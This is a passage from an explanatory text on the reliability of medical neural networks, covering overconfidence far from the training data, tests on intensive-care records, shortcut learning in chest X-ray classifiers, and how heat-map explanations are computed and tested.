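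If two classes had identical rows in that last region, the gap between their scores would not grow as the input moved farther out. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network. The theorem covers simple layered networks and those built from the usual components of image networks. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a network, doesn't solve the problem because it only divides all the scores by a fixed number. If that number is 10, the input has to go roughly ten times as far before the network is equally confident. Passing low-confidence cases to a doctor doesn't help either, because the network is highly confident about these distant inputs.

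An input need not be extremely far from the training data to get a confident prediction. The researchers took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until a network was 99.9% confident about what the image showed. The typical factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images because some pixel values exceeded the upper limit. But when the researchers forced the values back into the permitted range, more than 98% of the inputs still got a confidence above 95%.

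They then trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images. Accuracy on real images hardly changed. The factor rose to 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digit network but stayed at 9.9 for a network that recognised 100 kinds of object. The theorem also applies to the retrained networks, so the training can only delay the rise in confidence.

In the potassium example, only one value grows while the others stay fixed. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that the result also holds in this case if, in the last region, every measurement affects every class's score and the growing one affects no two classes equally. The condition fails when potassium is below 3.5. The hidden unit is then zero and potassium has no effect on the score, so the predicted risk stays at 27% however low the level falls. This constant prediction is no safer, because very low potassium can also disturb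 the heartbeat.

Training several networks and treating their disagreement as a warning is often suggested, but that disagreement can level off as a patient's values become more extreme. Suppose that as potassium rises, three networks out of five approach a risk of 0% and two approach 100%. The average settles at 40%, however high potassium goes. Ulmer and Cinà proved that four common measures of uncertainty level off in this way under similar conditions. The level depends on how much the networks happen to disagree. If all five approach 0%, or all five approach 100%, the group ends up as confident as a single network.

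*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) showed that the predictions of very wide ReLU networks, trained in the usual way, approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. These networks therefore extrapolate poorly in most nonlinear tasks. Predicting the danger from potassium is a nonlinear task, because the danger rises at both very low and very high levels.

### Methods that keep track of distance

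The radial basis function network, whose hidden units respond only near stored prototypes, behaves differently. Its score for class *k* is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l a_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}$$

where the x_l are the prototypes and γ sets how quickly the response fades with distance. Far from every prototype all the scores approach zero, so all the classes become equally likely. Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. With *C* classes, every probability is within ε of 1/C once the distance *r* to the nearest prototype satisfies

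$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1+C\varepsilon)}\right)$$

where *A* is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. Take two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, and ask for a probability within one percentage point of 50%. The formula gives a distance of 2.5. If the highest prototype is a patient with a potassium of 5.5, the network has fallen back to about 50% by the time the level reaches 8.0.

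A doctor would react to a predicted 50% risk of death, and rightly so if the patient's potassium were 8.0. But the network would give the same 50% for a harmless oddity in the record, so the program should report the patient's distance from the training data as well as the risk.

A method that looks up the most similar past patients, as one of the eight Pittsburgh models did, would find the patients at 5.5 mmol/L and base its prediction on their low death rate. That prediction would be almost as wrong as the ordinary network's, but the method could also show that its closest match was 2.5 mmol/L away. An ordinary network cannot provide this distance because its weights do not record the training patients' values.

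### Experiments on intensive-care records

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested whether a network's uncertainty could be used to identify patients unlike those it was trained on. They used American intensive-care records from two databases: 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital from MIMIC-III, and 38,072 stays at many hospitals in 2014 and 2015 from eICU. About 13% of the patients in each set died in hospital.

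The models predicted these deaths from 14 measurements taken over the first 48 hours, including blood pressure, heart rate, blood sugar, temperature and level of consciousness. Potassium was not among them. For each measurement, the researchers calculated six statistics, such as the minimum and the mean, over each of seven stretches of time, such as the first 10% or the last half, which gave the models 588 inputs.

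They compared eight models that predicted death:

- logistic regression;
- an ordinary neural network, and the same kind of network with its probabilities recalibrated;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction with different hidden units switched off at random;
- Bayes by Backprop, which learns a spread of plausible values for each weight;
- an ordinary ensemble, which averages several networks;
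- a bootstrapped ensemble, which trains each member on a different sample of patients;
- an anchored ensemble, which ties each member to its own random set of weights so that the members stay different.

Two more methods measured only how typical a record was, without predicting death. One was probabilistic principal component analysis, a statistical model. The other was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it. A poorly rebuilt record suggests an unusual patient.

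Most of the networks predicted death about equally well, with an AUC of 0.84 or 0.85. Logistic regression scored 0.835 on the Boston data and 0.823 on eICU. Bayes by Backprop never learned the task properly and scored 0.63 and 0.61. The researchers also used AUC to measure how well the networks detected unfamiliar patients. Here it meant the chance that a random unfamiliar patient got a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one.

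In the first experiment, Ulmer and colleagues picked one input at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, then repeated this for 100 different inputs. A useful measure of uncertainty should detect the corrupted records more easily as the factor grows. For most of the models, the detection score instead fell far below 0.5. These models were more confident about corrupted records than about genuine ones, as expected from the theorem. The two methods that judged how typical a record was, the anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop all did much better. Ulmer and colleagues attributed the anchored ensemble's success to the variety among its members. They suspected that Bayes by Backprop did well only because it had learned so little.

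A value 10,000 times too large is also the easiest kind to catch, with a simple check against permitted limits. The second experiment was closer to what happens in hospitals. The researchers trained the models without one group of patients, then tested whether the models' uncertainty was higher for that group. The groups included women, men, Black patients, white patients, planned admissions, emergency admissions, and people with kidney failure, epilepsy or thyroid disorders. Newborns in the Boston data were detected as different, but all the methods failed for the other groups, including the two that measured how typical a patient's data were.

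For most of these groups the failure did little visible harm, because the predictions were still good. In the Boston data, ordinary networks trained without any patients who had acute or unspecified kidney failure still scored about 0.78 on those patients. Networks trained without thyroid disorder patients scored 0.81 on them, and networks trained without planned admissions scored 0.88 on those. Low uncertainty about an unfamiliar group is not clearly a fault when the model predicts well for that group.

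On newborns, most of the models scored between 0.34 and 0.38, so they usually ranked a baby who died as safer than one who survived, but a warning was at least possible. On emergency admissions, the networks scored about 0.74, and their uncertainty estimates identified these patients barely better than guessing. Ulmer and colleagues considered this the dangerous combination, because a hospital might treat many such patients before anyone noticed that the predictions had become worse.

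Part of the drop in Boston may come from the much smaller training set rather than from unfamiliar patients. Emergency admissions made up 87% of the Boston stays, so a network trained without them had only the remaining 13% to learn from. In eICU, emergency admissions made up less than 3% of stays, and the recalibrated network still scored 0.82 on them after training without them.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained the models on either the Boston data or eICU and treated all the patients in the other collection as unfamiliar. The methods that measured how typical a patient was detected the unfamiliar patients best. The anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop had some success when trained on the Boston data and tested on eICU, but not the other way round. The two collections hardly overlapped when the researchers plotted them on one two-dimensional map.

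Yet an ordinary network trained on either collection scored 0.87 on the other, slightly higher than on held-out patients from its own collection. A system for detecting unfamiliar patients would have flagged nearly everyone at the new hospitals, even though the network worked as well there as before.

### Networks that fall back to the average

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight data sets of images and text, including one of skin images. They tested the networks on increasingly unfamiliar material, such as blurred pictures, sketches of objects that had appeared as photographs in training, and patients from other countries. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions usually moved towards one constant answer, close to the best a network could give without using the input. In classification, that answer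 gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. The theorem and the first intensive-care experiment suggest the opposite, that confidence rises as inputs become less familiar.

The researchers traced the effect through the network's layers. Training shapes each layer's weights to respond strongly to the few patterns that matter for the training examples. An unfamiliar image matches these patterns less well, so the weighted sums are smaller, and they shrink further in each later layer. By the last layer, little remains except the network's constants, which do not depend on the input. They found that these constants together gave almost exactly the average answer.

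Kang and colleagues' result does not contradict Hein and colleagues' theorem, because the two concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. A blurred photograph has pixel values of ordinary size in an unfamiliar arrangement, while a potassium value entered in the wrong unit is far too large, and a ReLU network passes the excess from layer to layer. The mathematical part of Kang and colleagues' argument covers only inputs of limited size, whereas Hein and colleagues' theorem about rising confidence requires inputs that can grow without limit.

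There were exceptions even among images. Some involved inputs that the researchers had deliberately altered to mislead the network. Another involved a network that estimated age from faces. When the researchers added scattered specks to the photographs, its estimates moved away from the average and towards old age. They guessed that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong answer if it resembles a pattern the network relies on, and nobody has worked out in general when this will happen.

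Falling back to the average can also mislead doctors. In the intensive-care data, the average prediction is a 13% risk of death. A doctor who saw that figure for a patient unlike any in the training data would take it for an ordinary patient's risk. The problem is worse with rare outcomes, because the average prediction for a rare disease is a confident no.

Kang and colleagues made the fallback more useful by training a network to predict the reward for each action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming one blindly earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4, or −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back to predicting average rewards will abstain. In their tests, the network abstained more often as images became less familiar, while a standard classifier almost never did. The method depends on the drift towards the average,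 so it does not protect against a potassium of 8.0 in a network whose confidence rises with distance from the training data.

### What "range" means with hundreds of measurements

Barnard and Wessels's reply assumed that one can tell which cases suit a network. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that with more than about 100 measurements per case, almost no new case lies inside the training data.

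Their argument uses the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. With one measurement, the hull is simply the stretch from the lowest value to the highest. With several, a new patient is outside the hull if some weighted sum of the measurements is higher for that patient than for every training patient. The more measurements there are, the more such sums exist, and the easier it is to hold the record in one of them. If *N* examples are spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions and *d* is large, a new example is likely to be inside the hull only if

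$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For the 588 inputs of the intensive-care models, that is about 5 × 10⁸⁵ patients. The Boston training set had about 14,800 stays, enough for about 38 inputs. This is only a rough guide, because real records do not fill a ball evenly and many of the 588 statistics nearly repeat each other. But in real data, too, more new cases fall outside the hull as the number of values per case grows. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers that an image network computes just before its final answer. The share of new photographs inside the hull of the training photographs was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

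These networks classify new photographs very well. The researchers concluded that networks extrapolate all the time and that an input's being outside the hull of the training data is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometric result but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. A point halfway along a bent wire is not on the straight line between the wire's ends, but it is between them when measured along the wire. He trained networks on two standard collections of small images and examined the 128 hidden units in the last layer before the answer. An autoencoder could compress their outputs to eight numbers, sometimes four, without loss of accuracy. In that smaller space, most of the test images were inside the hull of the training images.

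He also found that a test image's closeness to training examples was a better predictor than the hull of whether the network would classify it correctly. The better networks depended on closeness even more. His networks were small and his images simple, so it is unclear how far this holds for hospital records.

"Range" is most useful as a warning when it means closeness to past patients in the respects that affect the prediction. Closeness in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on the task and the network. The eICU patients were far from the Boston patients by most measures but close enough for predicting death. Defining the range as the convex hull of the training data makes it useless as a warning, because nearly every intensive-care patient falls outside it. A potassium of 8.0 is out of range on any definition when no training patient was above 5.5.

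### An extra class for unfamiliar patients

Another remedy gives the network an additional class that means "none of these". A simple version often fails for the reason given in the proof: far from the data all the scores are straight lines, and the extra class wins only in directions where its line is the steepest. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solved this by making the extra score grow faster than a straight line. If the last hidden layer outputs h₁ to h_m, the extra class gets the score

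$$u = b + w_1h_1^2 + \dots + w_mh_m^2$$

with every weight *w* positive. The ordinary scores grow in proportion to the hidden units, and *u* grows with their squares. Rashid and colleagues proved that for a ReLU network, under a condition like the one in the earlier theorem, the extra class wins for almost every input that moves far enough away.

The potassium example has one hidden unit, h = max(0, K − 3.5). Let the score for survival be 0, the score for death be −1 − 2h as before, and the score for "unfamiliar" be h² − 8.

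| Potassium (mmol/L) | Death | Survival | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 27% | 73% | 0.02% |
| 4.5 | 5% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 5.5 | 0.7% | 97.6% | 1.8% |
| 6.5 | 0.02% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 8.0 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | above 99.999% |

At a potassium of 8.0, the program would now pass the case to a doctor instead of making a prediction, and predictions within the training range hardly change. But the remedy works only in directions where the hidden units grow. At 2.0, in the top row, the hidden unit is zero, so its square is also zero, and the network does not flag the dangerously low potassium as unfamiliar.

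It also needs examples of unfamiliar cases to train on. The squared score ensures that the extra class eventually wins, but how soon depends on the weights and the constant, which the program learns from those examples. For an image network, developers can use pictures from another collection. For an intensive-care network, someone has to decide what counts as an unfamiliar patient, which can be hard. The emergency admissions in Boston differed from the other patients on 59% of the inputs, yet no method could reliably tell them apart.

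Layer normalisation limits this runaway confidence by rescaling a hidden layer's outputs to a standard size for each input. Rashid and colleagues point out that the scores then cannot grow without limit, so confidence cannot approach 100% simply because an input is far from the training data. Batch normalisation does not prevent this, because it fixes the scale from the training data. Even with layer normalisation, the limit on confidence could be as high as 99.9%, and the network could still make an overconfident prediction for the patient with a potassium of 8.0.

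## Chest X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Networks trained on chest X-rays sometimes pick up which hospital, scanner or ward a film came from, and base part of their answer on that. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. A network that relies on a shortcut can misread films from a new hospital, and the error may be hard to anticipate from the input. A program can compare a potassium of 8.0 with the levels in its training data, but a film from a new hospital may contain no unusual value, since its pixels range from black to white like those of any other film.

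### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained to detect pneumonia and tested on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The study used 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. According to labels taken from radiologists' reports, pneumonia was present in 1.2% of the NIH X-rays, 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

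Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker. Most of its films came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana films were of outpatients. Labelling also raised the hospital's pneumonia count, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

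The networks had about seven million weights each and read films shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels. Their AUCs were:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did worse on the other hospital's X-rays than on those from their own. Neither did clearly worse on the Indiana X-rays, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the AUCs there could easily be off by 0.08.

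The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 when tested on a mix of the two. Within each hospital, though, it was about as good as the network trained only on that hospital's X-rays. Its high score came from comparing patients at one hospital with patients at the other.

Zech and colleagues then trained a network to identify the hospital system each film came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. One clue was the metal marker that technicians put in the corner of a film to show left or right, but covering it would not have stopped the network from recognising the hospital system. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suspected the network was also using small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their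 images.

### Why recognising the hospital raises the score

Suppose two hospitals supply 100 films each, and 34 films from hospital A and one from hospital B show pneumonia. A model uses no information from the lungs and gives every film from A a higher risk than every film from B. The AUC is based on 5,775 pairs, each made up of one of the 35 films that show pneumonia and one of the 165 that do not.

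| Film with pneumonia | Film without | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 34 × 99 = 3,366 | right |
| A | A | 34 × 66 = 2,244 | tie |
| B | B | 1 × 99 = 99 | tie |
| B | A | 1 × 66 = 66 | wrong |

Counting ties as half, the AUC is (3,366 + 1,171.5) / 5,775, or 0.79. For two hospitals of equal size with pneumonia rates *p* and *q*, where *p* is the higher, the general formula is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2(p+q)(2-p-q)}$$

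Zech and colleagues found that ranking the real test films, which included far more from NIH, by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. This was higher than either single-hospital network scored at its own hospital, even though the ranking used no information about the patients' lungs.

The same arithmetic can account for the jointly trained network's AUC of 0.931. In about 73% of the pairs in the mixed test, the film with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the film without it came from NIH. If a network ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, and ranked films within each hospital as well as the jointly trained network did, its AUC would be about 0.93. This doesn't prove the jointly trained network worked that way. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals, yet it scored 0.862 on the mixed test, perhaps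 because Mount Sinai's patients really looked more ill.

Zech and colleagues tested the explanation by choosing X-rays so that only the pneumonia rates differed. Each training set drew on 10,000 patients from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The second column below comes from the formula, and the others come from their experiment.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
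|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on new films from the same hospitals. This gain disappeared on films from Indiana. All four unbalanced networks did significantly worse there than on new films from the original hospitals, but the Indiana scores are too uncertain to show that they did worse there than the balanced network.

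A network learns such a shortcut because it lowers the training error. With the 34% and 1% hospitals, a network that gives every film the average risk of 17.5% has a cross-entropy error of 0.46. Giving each film its own hospital's rate reduces the error to 0.35, a quarter less. The clues to the hospital are also often much easier to detect than a faint shadow in a lung.

A network that uses the hospital's pneumonia rate can give correct risks as long as it is used only at the hospitals it was trained on. Suppose the appearance of the lungs on a film multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four. The risk correctly rises from 34% to 67% at the first hospital and from 1% to 4% at the second. If a third hospital, where 1% of films show pneumonia, buys the same scanners as the first, the network gives the same film a risk of 67% there instead of the correct 4%.

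The same problem can arise within a single hospital. A network trained to tell Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department classified all 6,254 test films correctly. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in scanners only when they looked through the images.

### Networks for detecting COVID-19

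In the first year of the pandemic, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often taking the positive films from one source and the negative films from another. When all the films from one source are positive and all those from the other are negative, a network can reach an AUC of 1 by identifying the source alone.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach. They combined 408 positive films, which others had collected from journal figures and websites, with the 112,120 NIH films, all taken before COVID-19 existed. They also assembled a seemingly fairer set of 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative films from the Valencia region of Spain, although the negative films came from a single hospital and an earlier period.

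The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out films from the same sources as their training data. When the researchers tested each kind of network on the other kind's dataset, the AUCs fell to between 0.70 and 0.76, a loss of about half the networks' apparent advantage over guessing.

The researchers checked two other explanations for the drop in performance. The size of the network did not explain it, because simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, had as large a drop. The films from journals might also have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

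The researchers then looked for the features the networks used. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. A heat map is weak evidence by itself, so they edited films and measured how the score changed. Pasting the marker from a positive film onto a negative one raised the score from −13.86 to −0.01, which takes the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive films, also raised the score, but the probability stayed below 1%.

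Editing by hand tests only the features a researcher thinks of. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained another pair of networks to redraw negative films to look positive, and vice versa. The redrawn films had different markers and borders, but also denser or clearer lungs, which are real signs that the disease is present or absent. The COVID-19 networks usually gave the redrawn films the opposite classification.

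The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The networks lost about half their performance on outside films, and the researchers argued that shortcuts could explain part of the rest. In both sets of films, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, and either feature could be related to COVID-19. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much these features contributed to the scores on outside films.

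Poor training data was common in this field. A systematic review covering January to early October 2020 looked in detail at 62 papers on models that used X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. The reviewers judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use. Forty-eight of the papers tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Sixteen used pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as the comparison group, so a network could score well by telling children from adults.

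### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

A shortcut can also come from treatment. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a tube to drain it. The tube is much easier to see on an X-ray than the thin rim of air.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH films. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, so the team labelled drains throughout the test set. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the pneumothorax films showed a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.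 A hospital would want the network to find untreated cases, which can be fatal.

The asthma pattern in the Pittsburgh records probably came from treatment too, but those records listed asthma as a variable, whereas the NIH data had no labels for chest drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for unlabelled subgroups such as patients with drains.

A network can also do worse on a hidden subgroup without relying on a shortcut. The team studied a hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 that found 98% of fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures are harder to see, and they made up only 38 of the 643 fractures.

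The team described three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important subgroups and label them in the test data, but they may leave one out. A radiologist can look for patterns in the errors, as happened with the drains. A program can also sort the test films into clusters by the values of the network's hidden units and compare error rates. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of the films in the cluster with the most errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest. On a collection of bone X-rays, clustering failed to separate the known subgroups.

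### Why ordinary tests and range checks miss shortcuts

Like the asthma pattern, a shortcut also holds for the held-out patients, so it raises the test score. Testing at another hospital exposes shortcuts that exist only at the first one, such as a marker's typeface, but not the drain shortcut, because doctors everywhere use drains.

An answer based on a shortcut has support in the training data, unlike the prediction for a potassium of 8.0. The network learned a relation correctly but applies it where it no longer holds. Every pixel can be within its usual range, and the combination of pixels need not be obviously unusual.

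According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), small changes in how a hospital takes its images can make a network less accurate without triggering a program that measures how far a film is from the training films. The film of an untreated pneumothorax is even harder to catch, since it may come from the same scanner as the training films and differ from most of the positive training films only in having no chest tube.

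### Remedies

Pooling films from several hospitals is the most obvious remedy, but if disease rates differ between the hospitals, the network can learn to use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues' pooled network had the highest AUC in Indiana, 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on a single hospital's films. The extra films may have helped, but with only 39 cases of pneumonia, the difference could be due to chance.

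Balanced sampling gives every hospital's data the same proportion of ill patients, which removes the benefit of recognising the hospital. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, it lowered the AUC at the training hospitals to 0.739, but this was now a good guide to performance in Indiana, where the AUC was 0.732. Balancing discards many films and works only for recorded features. A set balanced by hospital can still be unbalanced by ward or by the presence of a chest drain.

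A developer can also change the training itself, by adding a penalty for hidden units that reveal the hospital. A second network tries to name the hospital from those hidden units, and the program minimises

$$E_{\text{disease}} - \lambda E_{\text{hospital}}$$

where *E* stands for each network's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The disease network is rewarded when the second network fails. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out methods of this kind for COVID-19 data by argument, without an experiment. If every positive film comes from one source and every negative film from another, hidden units that carry no information about the source carry none about the disease. The NIH and Mount Sinai films have a milder version of the problem. If the hidden units reveal nothing about the hospital, the average predicted risk has to be the same at both, although pneumonia was about 28 times as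 common at one of them.

It is better to collect suitable X-rays in the first place. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advised that every hospital in a study should supply both COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays, and that doctors should help identify likely shortcuts beforehand. Janizek said that changing the network's design had made little difference in their experiments, while changing the data had made a lot.

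### Large pretrained models

Developers now often start with a large model that has learned general features from huge numbers of images, then train it for a particular task. Some of these models lose little accuracy at new hospitals. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), researchers trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, and tested them on two others, including the NIH films. DINOv3, a general image model, was the best starting point, but the AUC fell by only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points in all five set-ups. Zech and colleagues had seen falls of 5.5 and 8.5 points between NIH and Mount Sinai, though for pneumonia alone and with very different disease rates. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (Shin and Marshall, 2025) also reported stable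 results across two collections for a model called CXR-Foundation.

These results are good evidence against heavy reliance on shortcuts peculiar to one hospital. They provide little evidence about reliance on drains, which appear in films from all hospitals. Differences between hospitals also still seem to matter. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that further training on as few as 30,000 films from one centre can produce a model that outperforms openly available ones at that centre.

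In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the drain shortcut in MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and radiology reports. They left its image network unchanged and trained small classifiers on the outputs of its layers. On the NIH films, the AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without. The gap was much larger for the older network, which had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.77.

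The small gap between the AUCs does not rule out that a network relied on drains. Pedersen and colleagues calculated one AUC among films with drains and another among films without. If a network added 3 to the score of every film with a drain, the order within each group would stay the same, and so would both AUCs. The drain labels were also unreliable. Another network had produced them for the films without pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

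Comparing the scores themselves avoids the problem with the AUC. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) did this for networks trained on two collections, and found that they predicted a higher probability of pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the condition. Pedersen and colleagues found that MedCLIP's confidence was similar for films with and without drains through most of its layers, but differed in the last few. Earlier experiments had found that small artificial marks added to images also had their effect in the last few layers. Pedersen and colleagues also found that the classifiers were overconfident.

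A network can also use other diseases on the same film as shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2025) introduced a program that edits real X-rays to add or remove a finding, and used it to test networks that look for many conditions at once. The results suggest that such networks may use one condition as evidence for another because the two often occur together. Edited films could also help developers correct a network by showing it the same chest with and without the misleading feature.

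Most of this evidence comes from changing or sorting the films and observing the network's output. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), which studies a newer type of image network, treats shortcut use as established but the mechanism inside the network as unknown. Its researchers knew of no earlier work identifying which parts of a medical network of this type carry out a shortcut.

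## Testing whether heat maps explain a chest X-ray reading

Developers often publish heat maps as evidence that a network bases its readings on the lungs and not on a marker in the corner of the film. In *PulmoX-Net*, a typical paper describing a chest X-ray network, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps of correctly classified films. They judged that 95 matched the expected abnormality at least partly, though nine showed the network responding to an artefact. A review like this can show that the maps look reasonable. It is harder to establish whether they accurately show how the network reached its answers, which depends partly on the method used to calculate the maps.

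### How a heat map is computed

The simplest kind is the gradient map. To make one, a program runs back-propagation with the weights held fixed and calculates how the score *s* for a diagnosis would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

The program then colours each pixel by the size of its *g*. The map shows which pixels the score is most sensitive to, and these may not be the pixels that produced it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network adds points for the brightness *x* of a chest drain, up to a limit of 5:

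$$s = 5 - \max(0,\; 5 - x)$$

On a film where x = 8, the score is 5 and all of it comes from the drain. But making the drain slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and the drain is blank on the heat map.

A method called integrated gradients deals with this by fading the film in from a blank image, averaging the gradient along the way, and multiplying that average by the total change in brightness. Here, as *x* rises from 0 to 8, the gradient is 1 until *x* reaches 5 and 0 after that. The average is 5/8, and multiplying by 8 gives 5, the drain's full contribution. But the result depends on the starting image. Starting from a grey image with *x* = 5 gives the drain a contribution of zero.

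Grad-CAM, probably the most widely used method, works on a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image network contains a set of grids, one for each pattern the network has learned. Each cell records how strongly the pattern appears in that part of the film. For a film 224 pixels wide, a common design has grids of 7 × 7 cells. The program first calculates how the score would change with each cell, and averages this over the grid to get a weight *a* for each pattern *k*. It then adds up the grids, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative totals with zero:

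$$a_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{c}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{k,c}}, \qquad H_c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k a_k A_{k,c}\Big)$$

where *A* is the strength of pattern *k* in cell *c*. Finally the program enlarges the grid of *H* values to the size of the film. The map shows where the film contains patterns that raise the score for the chosen diagnosis. It does not show which patterns they are, because the sum has merged them.

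### Two networks with the same heat map

Suppose an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, with the rim of air and the tip of a chest drain in the same cell of the grid. The last layer has one pattern for air and one for drains. Each pattern has a strength of 4 in that cell when its feature is present, and zero everywhere else. Network A gives the air pattern a weight of 0.5 and ignores the drain pattern, while Network B gives the drain pattern a weight of 0.5 and ignores the air pattern.

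| What is in the cell | Heat, network A | Heat, network B |
|---|---|---|
| Air and drain | 2 | 2 |
| Air only, before treatment | 2 | 0 |
| Drain only, after the lung has re-expanded | 0 | 2 |

The two heat maps are identical on the first film, and a radiologist would approve of both because they point to the collapsed lung. But Network B would miss the collapsed lung in the untreated patient. The maps don't show what each network responded to at that location. To tell the networks apart, somebody has to compare their predictions on films with and without drains, or edit the drain out of the first film.

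### Does the map depend on the network?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested heat maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and recalculating the map after each step. By the end, the network retained nothing it had learned, so a map that had explained the network's answers should have changed completely.

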